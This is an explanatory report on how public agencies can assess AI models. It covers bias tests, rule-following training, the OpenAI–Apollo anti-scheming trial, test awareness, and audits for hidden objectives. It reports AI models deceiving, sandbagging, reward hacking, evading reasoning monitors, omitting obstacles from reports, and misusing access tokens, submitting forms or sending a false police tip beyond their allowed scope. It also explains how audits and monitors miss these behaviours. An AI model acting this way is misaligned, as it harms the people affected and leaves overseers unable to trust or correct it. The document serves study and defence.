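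Arcuschin and colleagues automated part of the search. One language model reads some of the applications and suggests attributes that might matter. The software then creates pairs of applications that differ in one attribute, tests whether the decisions differ, and checks whether the tested model's written reasoning gives the attribute as a reason. In hiring, the method found a preference for Spanish speakers in one model. It works through an ordinary interface, so an agency could use it on a rented model, but it can test only the attributes the first model suggests. It also can't determine whether an attribute is a legitimate reason, as Spanish may be in a job dealing with the public.

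A model that accepted candidates at random would pass every test for equal treatment but would be useless for hiring. The models' judgments of merit also appear unreliable. When Karvonen and Marks told the open models to accept only candidates in about the top 10%, with General Motors as the employer, average acceptance rates in single runs ranged from 42% to 79%. The models saw one résumé at a time and could not compare candidates, but many screening tools would use them the same way. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), ChatGPT's faster model gave an average rating of 83 for a human resources job and its slower model gave 68, so an applicant's chances could depend on which model the employer had chosen.

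To check whether a ranking is valid, an employer has to compare it with a later outcome. *Better Together* (2025) did this for AI-run job interviews. Finalists chosen with information from those interviews passed the final human interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen by résumé screening. Final interviews are an imperfect measure of future job performance, but they provide a separate judgment of the candidate.

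Kupor's memo keeps the existing federal requirement to validate hiring methods, whether or not a use counts as high-impact. Kupor also asks agencies that screen résumés with AI to check samples for accuracy, especially decisions that would remove an applicant. To detect the kind of bias that Karvonen and Marks found, those samples would have to include the same application under different names. An agency could also test how independent its officials' reviews are by having some officials assess applications without seeing the AI's output, then comparing their decisions with those of colleagues who saw it.

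## Training models to follow written rules: what it changes and how tests can mislead

The correction used in the hiring experiments needs two contrasting groups, and a rule about incomplete files has no such pair. Developers teach rules mainly through behavioural training, which changes the model's weights.

Suppose a benefits office uses a language model to read case files and draft assessments of overpayments. If a file does not show a person's income for a fortnight, the model's specification requires it to state that the figure is missing and refer the case to an official, and never to estimate the figure. Robodebt's software estimated missing fortnightly income instead of referring the case to an official.

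### Four ways to teach one rule

The simplest method is demonstration, in which experienced staff write ideal replies to sample files. Where a payslip is missing, their reply names the fortnight and refers the case. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make each word of these replies more probable. The model learns whatever pattern the examples share, which may be narrower than the rule. If every sample file with missing income had a blank income field, the model might still divide an annual total by 26 when a file contains one.

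Judging replies is quicker than writing them, so developers also collect human preferences. The model drafts two replies to the same file, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, a second model learns to score replies. If replies A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the standard formula is

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

If a referral scores 2 and an estimate scores 1, raters should prefer the referral 73% of the time. The language model then writes many replies, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more common. The weak point is the rater, because someone who sees the reply but not the file may prefer a complete assessment to one with a gap in it. Training would then reward undisclosed estimates. NIST, the American standards agency, calls unintended solutions that earn a high reward "reward hacking".

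Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses written principles to train a model. The model drafts a reply, criticises the draft against a principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten versions. An AI grader, given the principles, then compares pairs of replies in place of human raters. The grader can compare far more replies than people could, but if it misreads a principle, it will repeat the mistake across all of them.

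In deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method from 2024, the model learns to reason about the rules before it answers. The developer shows a model the specification along with each sample file and keeps the answers whose reasoning applies the right rule. The developer then trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without the specification in the prompt. Reinforcement learning follows, with a grader that can see the specification. Before replying, the benefits assistant would write that the file has an annual total but no fortnightly figures, that the rule forbids estimates, and that it must therefore refer the case. Developers hope a model trained this way will also handle cases that no example covered, such as a foreign pension paid quarterly.

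### Training against covert rule-breaking

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a trial of deliberative alignment that the company ran with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The trial targeted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to a task. For example, an assistant might estimate someone's income and present the figure as recorded.

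The researchers trained versions of two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, on a short specification that prohibits covert actions and strategic deception. It also requires the model to report violations, treat doubtful cases as violations, and refuse and escalate if it cannot comply. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, the training data also included examples meant to stop the models from refusing ordinary requests.

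The tests consisted of 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers had built them separately so that they would not resemble the training tasks. One evaluation gives the model an impossible programming task and checks whether it falsely claims to have finished. In another, the model has to record values that exceed a required limit while under pressure to falsify the log. A third checks whether the model deliberately does badly when told that a high score will have an unwelcome consequence, such as the removal of some of its abilities.

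Training on written rules reduced covert actions about 30-fold, from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2% in a set of internal OpenAI conversations that resemble ordinary ChatGPT use and might lead a model to deceive, for example by claiming to have fixed a user's code. The two measures use different methods, and OpenAI does not fully understand why the second improved so much less. The second result is probably the better guide for a benefits office, because its prompts are more like everyday work. Neither result shows how often a model would fail on ordinary files, because both tests use situations likely to provoke deception.

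Some of the remaining failures cast doubt on the method's central idea. The Decoder reports that the models sometimes cited the rules correctly in their reasoning while taking covert actions, and at other times misquoted the rules to justify what they did. So an auditor who found the rule on missing income in the assistant's reasoning would still have to check the figure against the file.

The effects of the training were also less permanent than the low rates suggest. When researchers trained the model further for performance alone, it acted deceptively more often again and referred to the specification less. Researchers had deliberately given another version of the model a goal of sabotage. The training suppressed that goal, but hostile prompts could bring it back.

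### When a model suspects a test

The models often speculated in their reasoning that someone was testing them. To see whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers edited the reasoning. Covert actions increased when they removed statements about being tested and decreased when they inserted them. This is good evidence that test awareness itself lowered the measured rates. The training against covert actions also made the models more aware of tests, so part of the improvement may disappear in real use.

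A simple formula shows how much this could distort the result:

measured rate = *a* × *v*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *v*₀.

Here *a* is the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test, *v*₁ is its rate of covert actions in those cases, and *v*₀ is its rate in the others. An agency needs to know *v*₀, because a model doing routine work will seldom have reason to suspect a test. Suppose that before training a model suspects a test in 20% of cases, and takes covert actions in 5% of those cases and 15% of the others. The measured rate is 13%. After training it suspects a test in 90% of cases, and takes covert actions in none of those cases and 4% of the others. The measured rate is now 0.4%, so it has fallen by a factor of more than 30, while *v*₀ has fallen by a factor of less than four. The two measured rates match those for o3, and the other figures are invented.

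Models can also become aware of tests through training other than safety training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines an earlier stage of o3's training that rewarded success at difficult tasks and included no alignment tests. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also measured what they call metagaming, a broader habit of reasoning about scoring or oversight outside the scenario. They compared the model near the end of this stage with the version of o3 released after alignment training.

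| Test | Metagaming, before → after | Misaligned actions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately doing badly | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

Despite the apparent success in the first row, OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model now acts well for the right reasons or has merely stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. In the second row, both rates rose, so a model that thinks about being watched does not always behave better. On the impossible programming task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

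In real use, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of a sample of its staff's recent coding conversations and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies. The samples came from different models and the counts may miss some cases, but the rates are far lower than in the tests. A model's behaviour in tests can therefore reflect a kind of reasoning that rarely appears in its everyday work.

Later models have the same problem. According to Upstox, Anthropic found that suspecting a test had a "moderate effect" on Claude Opus 4.6, generally making it more compliant. The company believes it can still detect important problems because it also examines the model's internals and its behaviour in pilot deployments. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reports more signs of test awareness than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2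 Astra and Sol* add that the new model was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. It was also more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its own work, which in a benefits office could mean not mentioning a missing payslip.

An agency can make its tests harder for the assistant to recognise by running closed cases through the same software and prompts that staff use, without dramatic instructions or obvious traps. It can then compare the results with a check of live cases. If the assistant estimates missing incomes in 1% of test files and 5% of similar live ones, the test understated the problem, whatever the reason.

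### Working around a restriction

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations or internal work. Some of the sites were run by US federal, state and local agencies. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as persistence, meaning that when Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

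In one evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 had to identify the place shown in a photograph. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the model couldn't click through a government property map as a person would. It found access tokens, strings of characters that work like passwords, and queried the map's server directly. During internal use, the same model used a token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying the required fee.

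In another case, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian-language report, adds that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Police systems flagged the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police called the delay "unacceptable". The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* points out that the model's instructions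 prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms.

Better obedience would have prevented only some of these incidents. Training against rule-breaking should reduce conduct such as taking tokens to get round a limit. The police tip also exposed a gap in the specification. In a separate evaluation, Haiku was instructed to stop before the final submission but submitted several times because it wrongly predicted that another confirmation page would appear. Anthropic interprets the police case as Claude producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone. If so, treating the task as an exercise made the model less careful, the opposite of what happened in the OpenAI experiment.

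Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the incidents minimal. A failure rate can't be calculated from them without knowing how many tasks Claude completed properly. The company moved some evaluations offline, restricted its web tools and built software to detect and block unintended actions. The White House also began requiring AI companies to notify affected parties, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Anthropic's measures work even when a model's training fails, and a public body can use similar ones, such as denying the benefits assistant access to the payment system.

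Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found similar behaviour, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes five models from OpenAI and Anthropic that used shortcuts or prohibited actions in simulated hacking tasks with clear rules. GPT-5.4's cheating rate was 14.1%.

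### A rule that prefers failure

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, addresses this kind of persistence. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, the model should fail a task if completing it would break the code. The code also prohibits the model from bypassing restrictions in its environment or exceeding its authorised scope. On the same principle, a benefits assistant with a noon deadline would hand over an incomplete assessment rather than invent a missing income figure.

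The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* reports that the model must consider any violation a failure. Whether training instils this depends on how the developer scores an honest stop. Suppose a completed assessment earns 1 point and a referral earns *s*. An estimate earns 1 point if the grader misses it and nothing if the grader catches it, which happens with probability *q*. The estimate then earns 1 − *q* on average, so training favours the referral only if

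*s* > 1 − *q*.

If the grader catches 60% of estimates, a referral must score more than 0.4 to beat estimating. If referrals and caught estimates both score zero, estimating has the higher expected score unless the grader catches every case. A developer could deduct points for violations or raise *s*, but a model that earns almost full marks for referrals may start referring files it could have completed.

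It is not yet known whether the rule works. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), Microsoft had not trained its current models on the code and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027.

### What an agency can change

An agency's choice of model probably affects how its AI system behaves more than anything else the agency controls. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that compares how models behave as agents. In its test of reward hacking across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

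The ranking depends on the hazard being tested. Two other Google models did best against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Attackers succeeded against them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for an open-weight Nvidia model. An agency whose assistant reads documents from the public should look at both tests.

Averages can also hide a concentrated weakness. A model that cheated every time in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, but an agency whose work resembled that one scenario would see far more cheating than that. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports Gray Swan's argument that the rate should be very close to zero because AI agents encounter opportunities to cheat many times a day. The developer of the model with the lowest cheating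 rate also reports that the model's test awareness has increased, which may partly explain the result.

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to change a model's behaviour, but also the least dependable. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* tested OpenAI and Anthropic models in four scenarios and found that behaviour resembling reward hacking varied greatly with the wording. Instructions against bias were similarly unreliable in the hiring experiments. The office should still put its rule on missing income in the prompt, but it needs to repeat its tests whenever someone edits the text.

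Some agencies may also train a model further on their own files, which can change its behaviour in unrelated areas. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the model's reply contained a security flaw and did not mention it. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none.

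Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a security class. The change therefore depended on the apparent betrayal of an unsuspecting user, not on the flawed code alone. A model uses the same weights for all tasks, so the easiest way for training to make such replies more likely may be to strengthen a general disposition to harm the user. In another version, the researchers trained the model to write flawed code only when a trigger phrase appeared. Its misaligned answers to other questions also appeared only with the trigger, so tests without the phrase would have missed them.

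The effects of less extreme training can also spread. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* found that training a model to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm greatly increased its cheating on more serious ones. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic experiment from November 2025 in which a model trained on real programming tasks began hiding its intentions and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do either. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts restored good behaviour in conversations, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

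Such effects are not inevitable. OpenAI ran some of the same tests on o3 after the training that had increased its metagaming, and found no broad misalignment of this kind. No published experiment appears to have tested the effect with benefit files, which would contain mostly good work. But if past officials often estimated missing incomes without recording it, training on their assessments would teach the assistant to do the same, and might make it less candid about other gaps. The office should remove such examples before training, and then rerun all its tests of conduct as well as those of the skill it wanted to improve, because performance training alone weakened the safeguards in the OpenAI and Apollo Research experiment. Placing the relevant documents in the prompt instead of training on them avoids this risk, since it leaves the weights unchanged.

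Only the developer controls the original training, including the rewards that may have taught the model to cheat. The developer also decides who can read the model's full reasoning. To study test awareness, Apollo Research needed special access to o3's hidden reasoning, which an ordinary customer would not have. Microsoft's draft places the code above the policies of the organisation using the model, and those policies above the user's instructions. A benefits office could add its rule on missing income but could not remove the requirement that the model accept correction or shutdown. An agency has to rely on its contract to influence anything that ranks above its own policies.

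Hosting an open-weight model gives an agency more control, including the option of correcting activations. But iAfrica reports that open-weight models were generally more vulnerable to manipulation in Gray Swan's tests, and several were among the worst for cheating. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, points out that an organisation hosting its own model depends on the alignment already built into it.

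### Could aligned models need less procedure?

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that much administrative procedure exists because courts cannot see what officials are trying to achieve. Officials have careers, beliefs and habits that only partly match their agency's purpose, so the law requires records and reasons as indirect evidence of their aims. Training acts on a model's objectives more directly than pay or discipline acts on an employee's. Caputo reasons that if developers could verify that a model pursues the objectives in a statute, overseers could spend less effort looking for hidden motives and more on checking whether the model achieves those objectives.

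The comparison with human officials is fair, because a caseworker's stated reasons may not be the real ones. But an agency can run a model through thousands of test files overnight, which it can't do with a caseworker, and it can reuse the tests for every office that runs the same version of the model.

Caputo writes that training has "in some sense" made the objectives the system's own, but this is difficult to verify. The experiment with o3 supports a weaker conclusion, that training greatly reduced one kind of misconduct in tests. It did not establish how much of the reduction came from following the rules and how much from recognising the tests, and further training partly reversed the reduction. Caputo acknowledges that the methods are immature and may never become reliable enough, and describes this part of the proposal as speculative.

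Caputo also concedes that a system can be aligned to the wrong objective, and Robodebt shows how serious this exception is. A language model that averaged incomes faithfully would have passed any test of alignment with the scheme's specification, but the method itself was unlawful, which recipients' appeals helped to expose. A bad specification is also more dangerous in one respect when a model follows it faithfully, because no official is left to notice that a particular debt makes no sense and decline to raise it.

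Verified alignment could therefore justify dropping some records kept only to show that an official acted in good faith. Notice to the person affected, access to the evidence and a right of appeal would still be needed, since they can reveal errors in the objective itself. Caputo would also keep procedures that let people take part and give decisions legitimacy. The article proposes a "material-model-change trigger", which would require new legal process when an update effectively amends the rule a system applies.

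## Finding a hidden objective: audits of deliberately altered models

An agency that buys a language model rarely sees how the developer trained it. The agency receives the finished weights, or only access through an interface, and has to find out whether the model pursues an undisclosed aim. Hospitals face a similar problem with commercial prediction models. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) points out that hospitals can often reach these models only through an interface that returns predictions.

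A model can develop a hidden aim by accident, for example when graders reward a benefits assistant for estimating missing incomes. A developer could also add one on purpose, perhaps to favour its own products, or an outsider could plant one by tampering with the training data. Asking the model about its aims is a poor test, because the same training may have taught it to deny them.

Nobody knows all the hidden aims of real models, so researchers can't use those models to measure how many an audit would miss. Instead, they run exercises called auditing games, in which they plant an objective in a model and test whether auditors who haven't been told what it is can find it.

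### A model trained to please its graders

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, which score responses in place of human raters during training. An assistant with this objective writes whatever reward models tend to score highly, whether or not it helps the user.

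In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Meta's Llama 3.3 in the same three stages. The model first learned from invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for replies that recommend films, quote a country's population or use needless decimal places. Further training then made the model more likely to exploit these biases. The researchers left five biases out of this stage, but the model exploited those as well, which suggests that it had learned the general aim and not just individual habits.

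In the last stage, the researchers trained the model to resist questioning, and its confession rate fell to nearly zero. Before that stage, when a user asked why it had given a percentage and then repeated it as odds, its answer cited a bias in reward models. Afterwards, it answered that it simply found odds helpful.

In the original exercise, four teams of people investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later study of many altered models, reports that three of them found it. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%, and the teams couldn't try again once they knew the answer.

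### Searching the data and probing the behaviour

One way to find such an objective is to search the training data by meaning rather than exact wording. An auditor who notices that the model keeps recommending films could search for documents about AI systems and film recommendations, and would probably find the invented documents on reward models. This method requires a clue about what to search for and access to the training data, which developers rarely give customers.

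Behavioural probing needs access only to a model's inputs and outputs, although some versions need more control over the input than an ordinary chat window allows. For example, the auditor can have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because a model that has learned to conceal information as the assistant may not conceal it in another role. The auditor can also have the model continue an unfinished text about an assistant that behaves strangely.

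In the original exercise, having the model write the user's message revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a text did so in 11.4%. Even at the lower rate, an auditor reading 100 samples would have a 70% chance of seeing at least one that was revealing. But both methods almost always failed on the rebuilt model.

### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder lets an auditor examine a model's activations without deciding in advance what to look for. The correction in the hiring experiments used a direction that researchers had derived from two chosen groups. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions, called features, from a model's activations on a large body of text. It describes each activation as a combination of a few of these features.

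In the standard version, the strength of feature *i* for an activation **v** is

*f*ᵢ = max(0, **e**ᵢ·**v** + *a*ᵢ),

where the software learns both **e**ᵢ and *a*ᵢ. It then rebuilds the activation from the active features:

**w** = **c** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …

Each **d** is a direction of length 1, and **c** is a starting point that is the same for every activation. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following as small as possible on average:

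|**v** − **w**|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

The squared term is the error in the reconstructed activation. The λ term penalises the use of features, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active.

Suppose an activation is (4, 3), the starting point is zero, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). Strengths of 4 on (1, 0) and 3 on (0, 1) rebuild the activation exactly, with a penalty of 7λ. A strength of 5 on (0.8, 0.6) also rebuilds it exactly, with a penalty of only 5λ, so training favours the description with one feature. A person or a language model labels a feature by reading the passages on which that feature is most active.

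In the rebuilt model, one feature became active when the model recommended films, quoted populations, added needless decimals or urged people to vote. These habits have no obvious connection, but the same feature was also active on the invented documents about reward models, so an auditor could in principle use it to trace the habits to their cause. However, the researchers already knew the cause when they found the feature, and they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that did not. In the original Llama, the feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so its label would have been a poor clue.

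In one AuditBench case, sparse autoencoder features led a blind auditor to the hidden behaviour. The altered model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. An automated auditor with ordinary chat access identified this in one of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, the auditor saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, questioned the model about AI policy, and succeeded in eight of 16. Two black-box methods did better, each succeeding in 15 of 16.

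### Automated auditors on 56 altered models

An automated auditor can repeat an audit many times without remembering the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic researchers reported in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that a language model agent found the objective of the original altered model in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its early guesses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to success. The researchers had used this model while developing the agent, so these rates may not hold for other models.

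AuditBench is broader, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Successful attempts |
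|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | Black-box, with control of the raw input | 58.0% |
| Many varied conversations in which the model writes the user's message | Black-box, with control of the raw input | 53.2% |
| Many varied replies that the auditor begins and the model finishes | Black-box, with control of the raw input | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated testing tool | Black-box | 30.9% |
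| Activations shifted towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second model to write many different inputs. When the auditor had to write the inputs itself, it did no better with the same techniques than with ordinary chat, partly because it often didn't use them. Even the 58% figure somewhat overstates the audit's usefulness, since an agency would receive ten guesses and still have to work out which of them, if any, was right.

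The benefit of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had altered the model. Half the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from example conversations. The researchers then gave each model either weaker or stronger training not to confess. For document-trained models with the weaker training, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference for conversation-trained models with the weaker training, and they lowered the rate by more than three percentage points for both kinds of model with the stronger training. Conversation-trained models with the stronger training were the hardest to audit. The average success rate across all tools was 22.2% for this group, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

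Extra tools can make an audit worse by distracting the auditor. Models with activations shifted towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the auditor followed these false leads. In other cases the auditor had good evidence but failed to use it. One altered model secretly cheated on programming tests, and its features pointed to programming contests, but the auditor asked only generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might therefore make better use of the same white-box tools.

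An auditor with access to the weights can also add to the model. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 with known behaviours, then trained one small set of extra weights that makes each version describe its own behaviour. These weights can be attached to a new model built from the same base to make it describe its behaviour too. With this tool, an auditor succeeded in 59% of attempts on AuditBench's models. This is a clear gain over the 44% for the best other white-box tool, but no real improvement on the 58% that AuditBench reports for its best black-box tool. With the extra weights, the rebuilt model from the 2025 exercise revealed 16 of its 52 biases, compared with two without the weights, but never the aim behind the biases.

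### Harmless models that look guilty

All 56 models in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so its success rates don't show how often an audit would wrongly flag a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which Britain's AI Security Institute tested this. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they performed below their ability in a test. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five correctly. They had missed one sandbagger and flagged all three harmless models.

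The auditors relied too heavily on reading transcripts and varying prompts, and the harmless models' odd habits, such as double negatives, looked suspicious. Probes, which look for an activation pattern associated with deception, gave better evidence but also false alarms. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the auditors classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance. Such training is therefore a useful precaution, but it also improved some harmless models, so it did not reliably distinguish them from the sandbaggers.

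An automated auditor made similar mistakes in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026). It correctly concluded in 8% to 53% of attempts, depending on the prompt, that an unaltered Llama model had no hidden quirk. When the prompt forbade the model to deny having goals, the auditor typically reported a vague aim of keeping users engaged, which could apply to almost any chatbot.

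If few models have hidden objectives, most audit flags will be false, as with flags on benefit claims. For example, if one model in 100 has a hidden objective, and an audit flags 58% of models with one and 47% of models without one, about 99% of its flags are false. The two rates come from different experiments, but the example shows why an agency should treat a flag as a reason to look for evidence that others can check.

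*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's test of its own pre-release audit. A researcher and an automated auditor were given five models, three of which sabotaged Anthropic's work. The researcher classified all five correctly within two hours, but the automated auditor's summary and scores revealed only one saboteur. The evidence against the other two was in individual conversations and didn't show up in the average scores. The researcher found it by reading the worst-scoring conversations. The test was easy because nobody had trained the models to hide their sabotage.

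### Planted objectives and natural ones

Planted objectives may be easier to find than natural ones. Narrow training can leave traces in the model's activations that are unrelated to the prompt, so an auditor can look for concepts that the prompt does not explain. The cause of a naturally arising behaviour is often something in the prompt itself, and an auditor learns little from a tool that shows the model is processing that part of the prompt.

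In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this on odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma-3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30, so the names had caused the error. They collected many such experiments and asked another model to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve its predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never linked them as cause and effect.

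White-box tools could still help find hidden objectives despite this result. They would be most valuable for questions that editing the prompt cannot settle, since anyone who can edit the prompt can test the effect of a change instead of predicting it. But for an agency that has noticed odd behaviour, editing prompts is both better and cheaper. Investigating one behaviour this way cost about $1 to $2 and required only black-box access.

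How researchers plant a behaviour also affects the audit's result. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases in medical models, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients or more aggressive treatment for young ones. Across 163 models, an automated auditor was best at finding the racial bias and worst at finding the age bias. With black-box access, its success was closely correlated with how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. Some training methods also damaged the models' medical knowledge or made their reasoning unnatural. This damage was related to how much the auditing tools revealed, so a method that works on these models may not work on undamaged ones.

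In other respects, objectives that arise by accident could be easier to find. The model may not have been trained to deny them, and its written reasoning may reveal them. A deliberate attack is probably the worst case. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), black-box methods detected none of the planted loyalties until the auditors knew the intended beneficiary, and only a few after that.

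### What a clean result is worth

Let *p* be the probability before the audit that a model has a hidden objective, *c* the chance that the audit finds one if it exists, and *f* the chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. If the audit finds nothing, the probability that the model has a hidden objective is

*p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose an agency thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If the audit catches 58% of hidden objectives and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to 2.2%. If it catches only 22%, the success rate for the hardest models in AuditBench, a clean result lowers the chance to 3.9%. False alarms also make a clean result less informative, because fewer harmless models pass. If the audit catches 58% of hidden objectives but also flags 47% of harmless models, the chance after a clean result is 4.0%.

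Repeating an audit helps only if it missed the objective by chance. In AuditBench, the auditor using ordinary chat found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to agree with users' mistakes in only 17. More attempts would probably expose the second behaviour. But they would not reveal an objective that the method cannot detect, such as one that appears only in a situation no tester thinks of.

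A clean result can also be weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested, though realistic material makes an audit harder to recognise. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor real prompts, tool definitions and code for programming tasks. The score for how hard audit conversations were to tell from real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

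An agency can get stronger evidence by testing for specific aims. It can't search for every possible aim, but it can list those that would do most harm in its own work. For example, a procurement office could check whether an assistant favours the company that made it by swapping the suppliers' names in 300 randomly chosen bids. If no recommendation changed, the rule of three would put the true rate of changed recommendations for similar bids below about 1%, a kind of limit that an open-ended audit can't provide.

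### Government testers and embedded assessors

Few agencies could run a full audit themselves, but government institutes and outside groups test some models before release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI says it has worked with the American and British AI safety institutes and with independent organisations. Assessors received early versions of o3 and the final release candidates. The American institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the British one is now called the AI Security Institute. The British institute also published the sandbagging game and the findings on cheating.

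OpenAI describes this outside testing as an additional layer of validation for "key risks", which is much weaker than certifying that a model has no hidden objective. Tests before release also can't cover an agency's own prompts or any further training a contractor does after the sale.

Outside assessors gained much deeper access during 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning.

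On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its findings without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in set categories, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. METR can say publicly if it finds the redactions excessive, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Other assessors have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosafety organisation, carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

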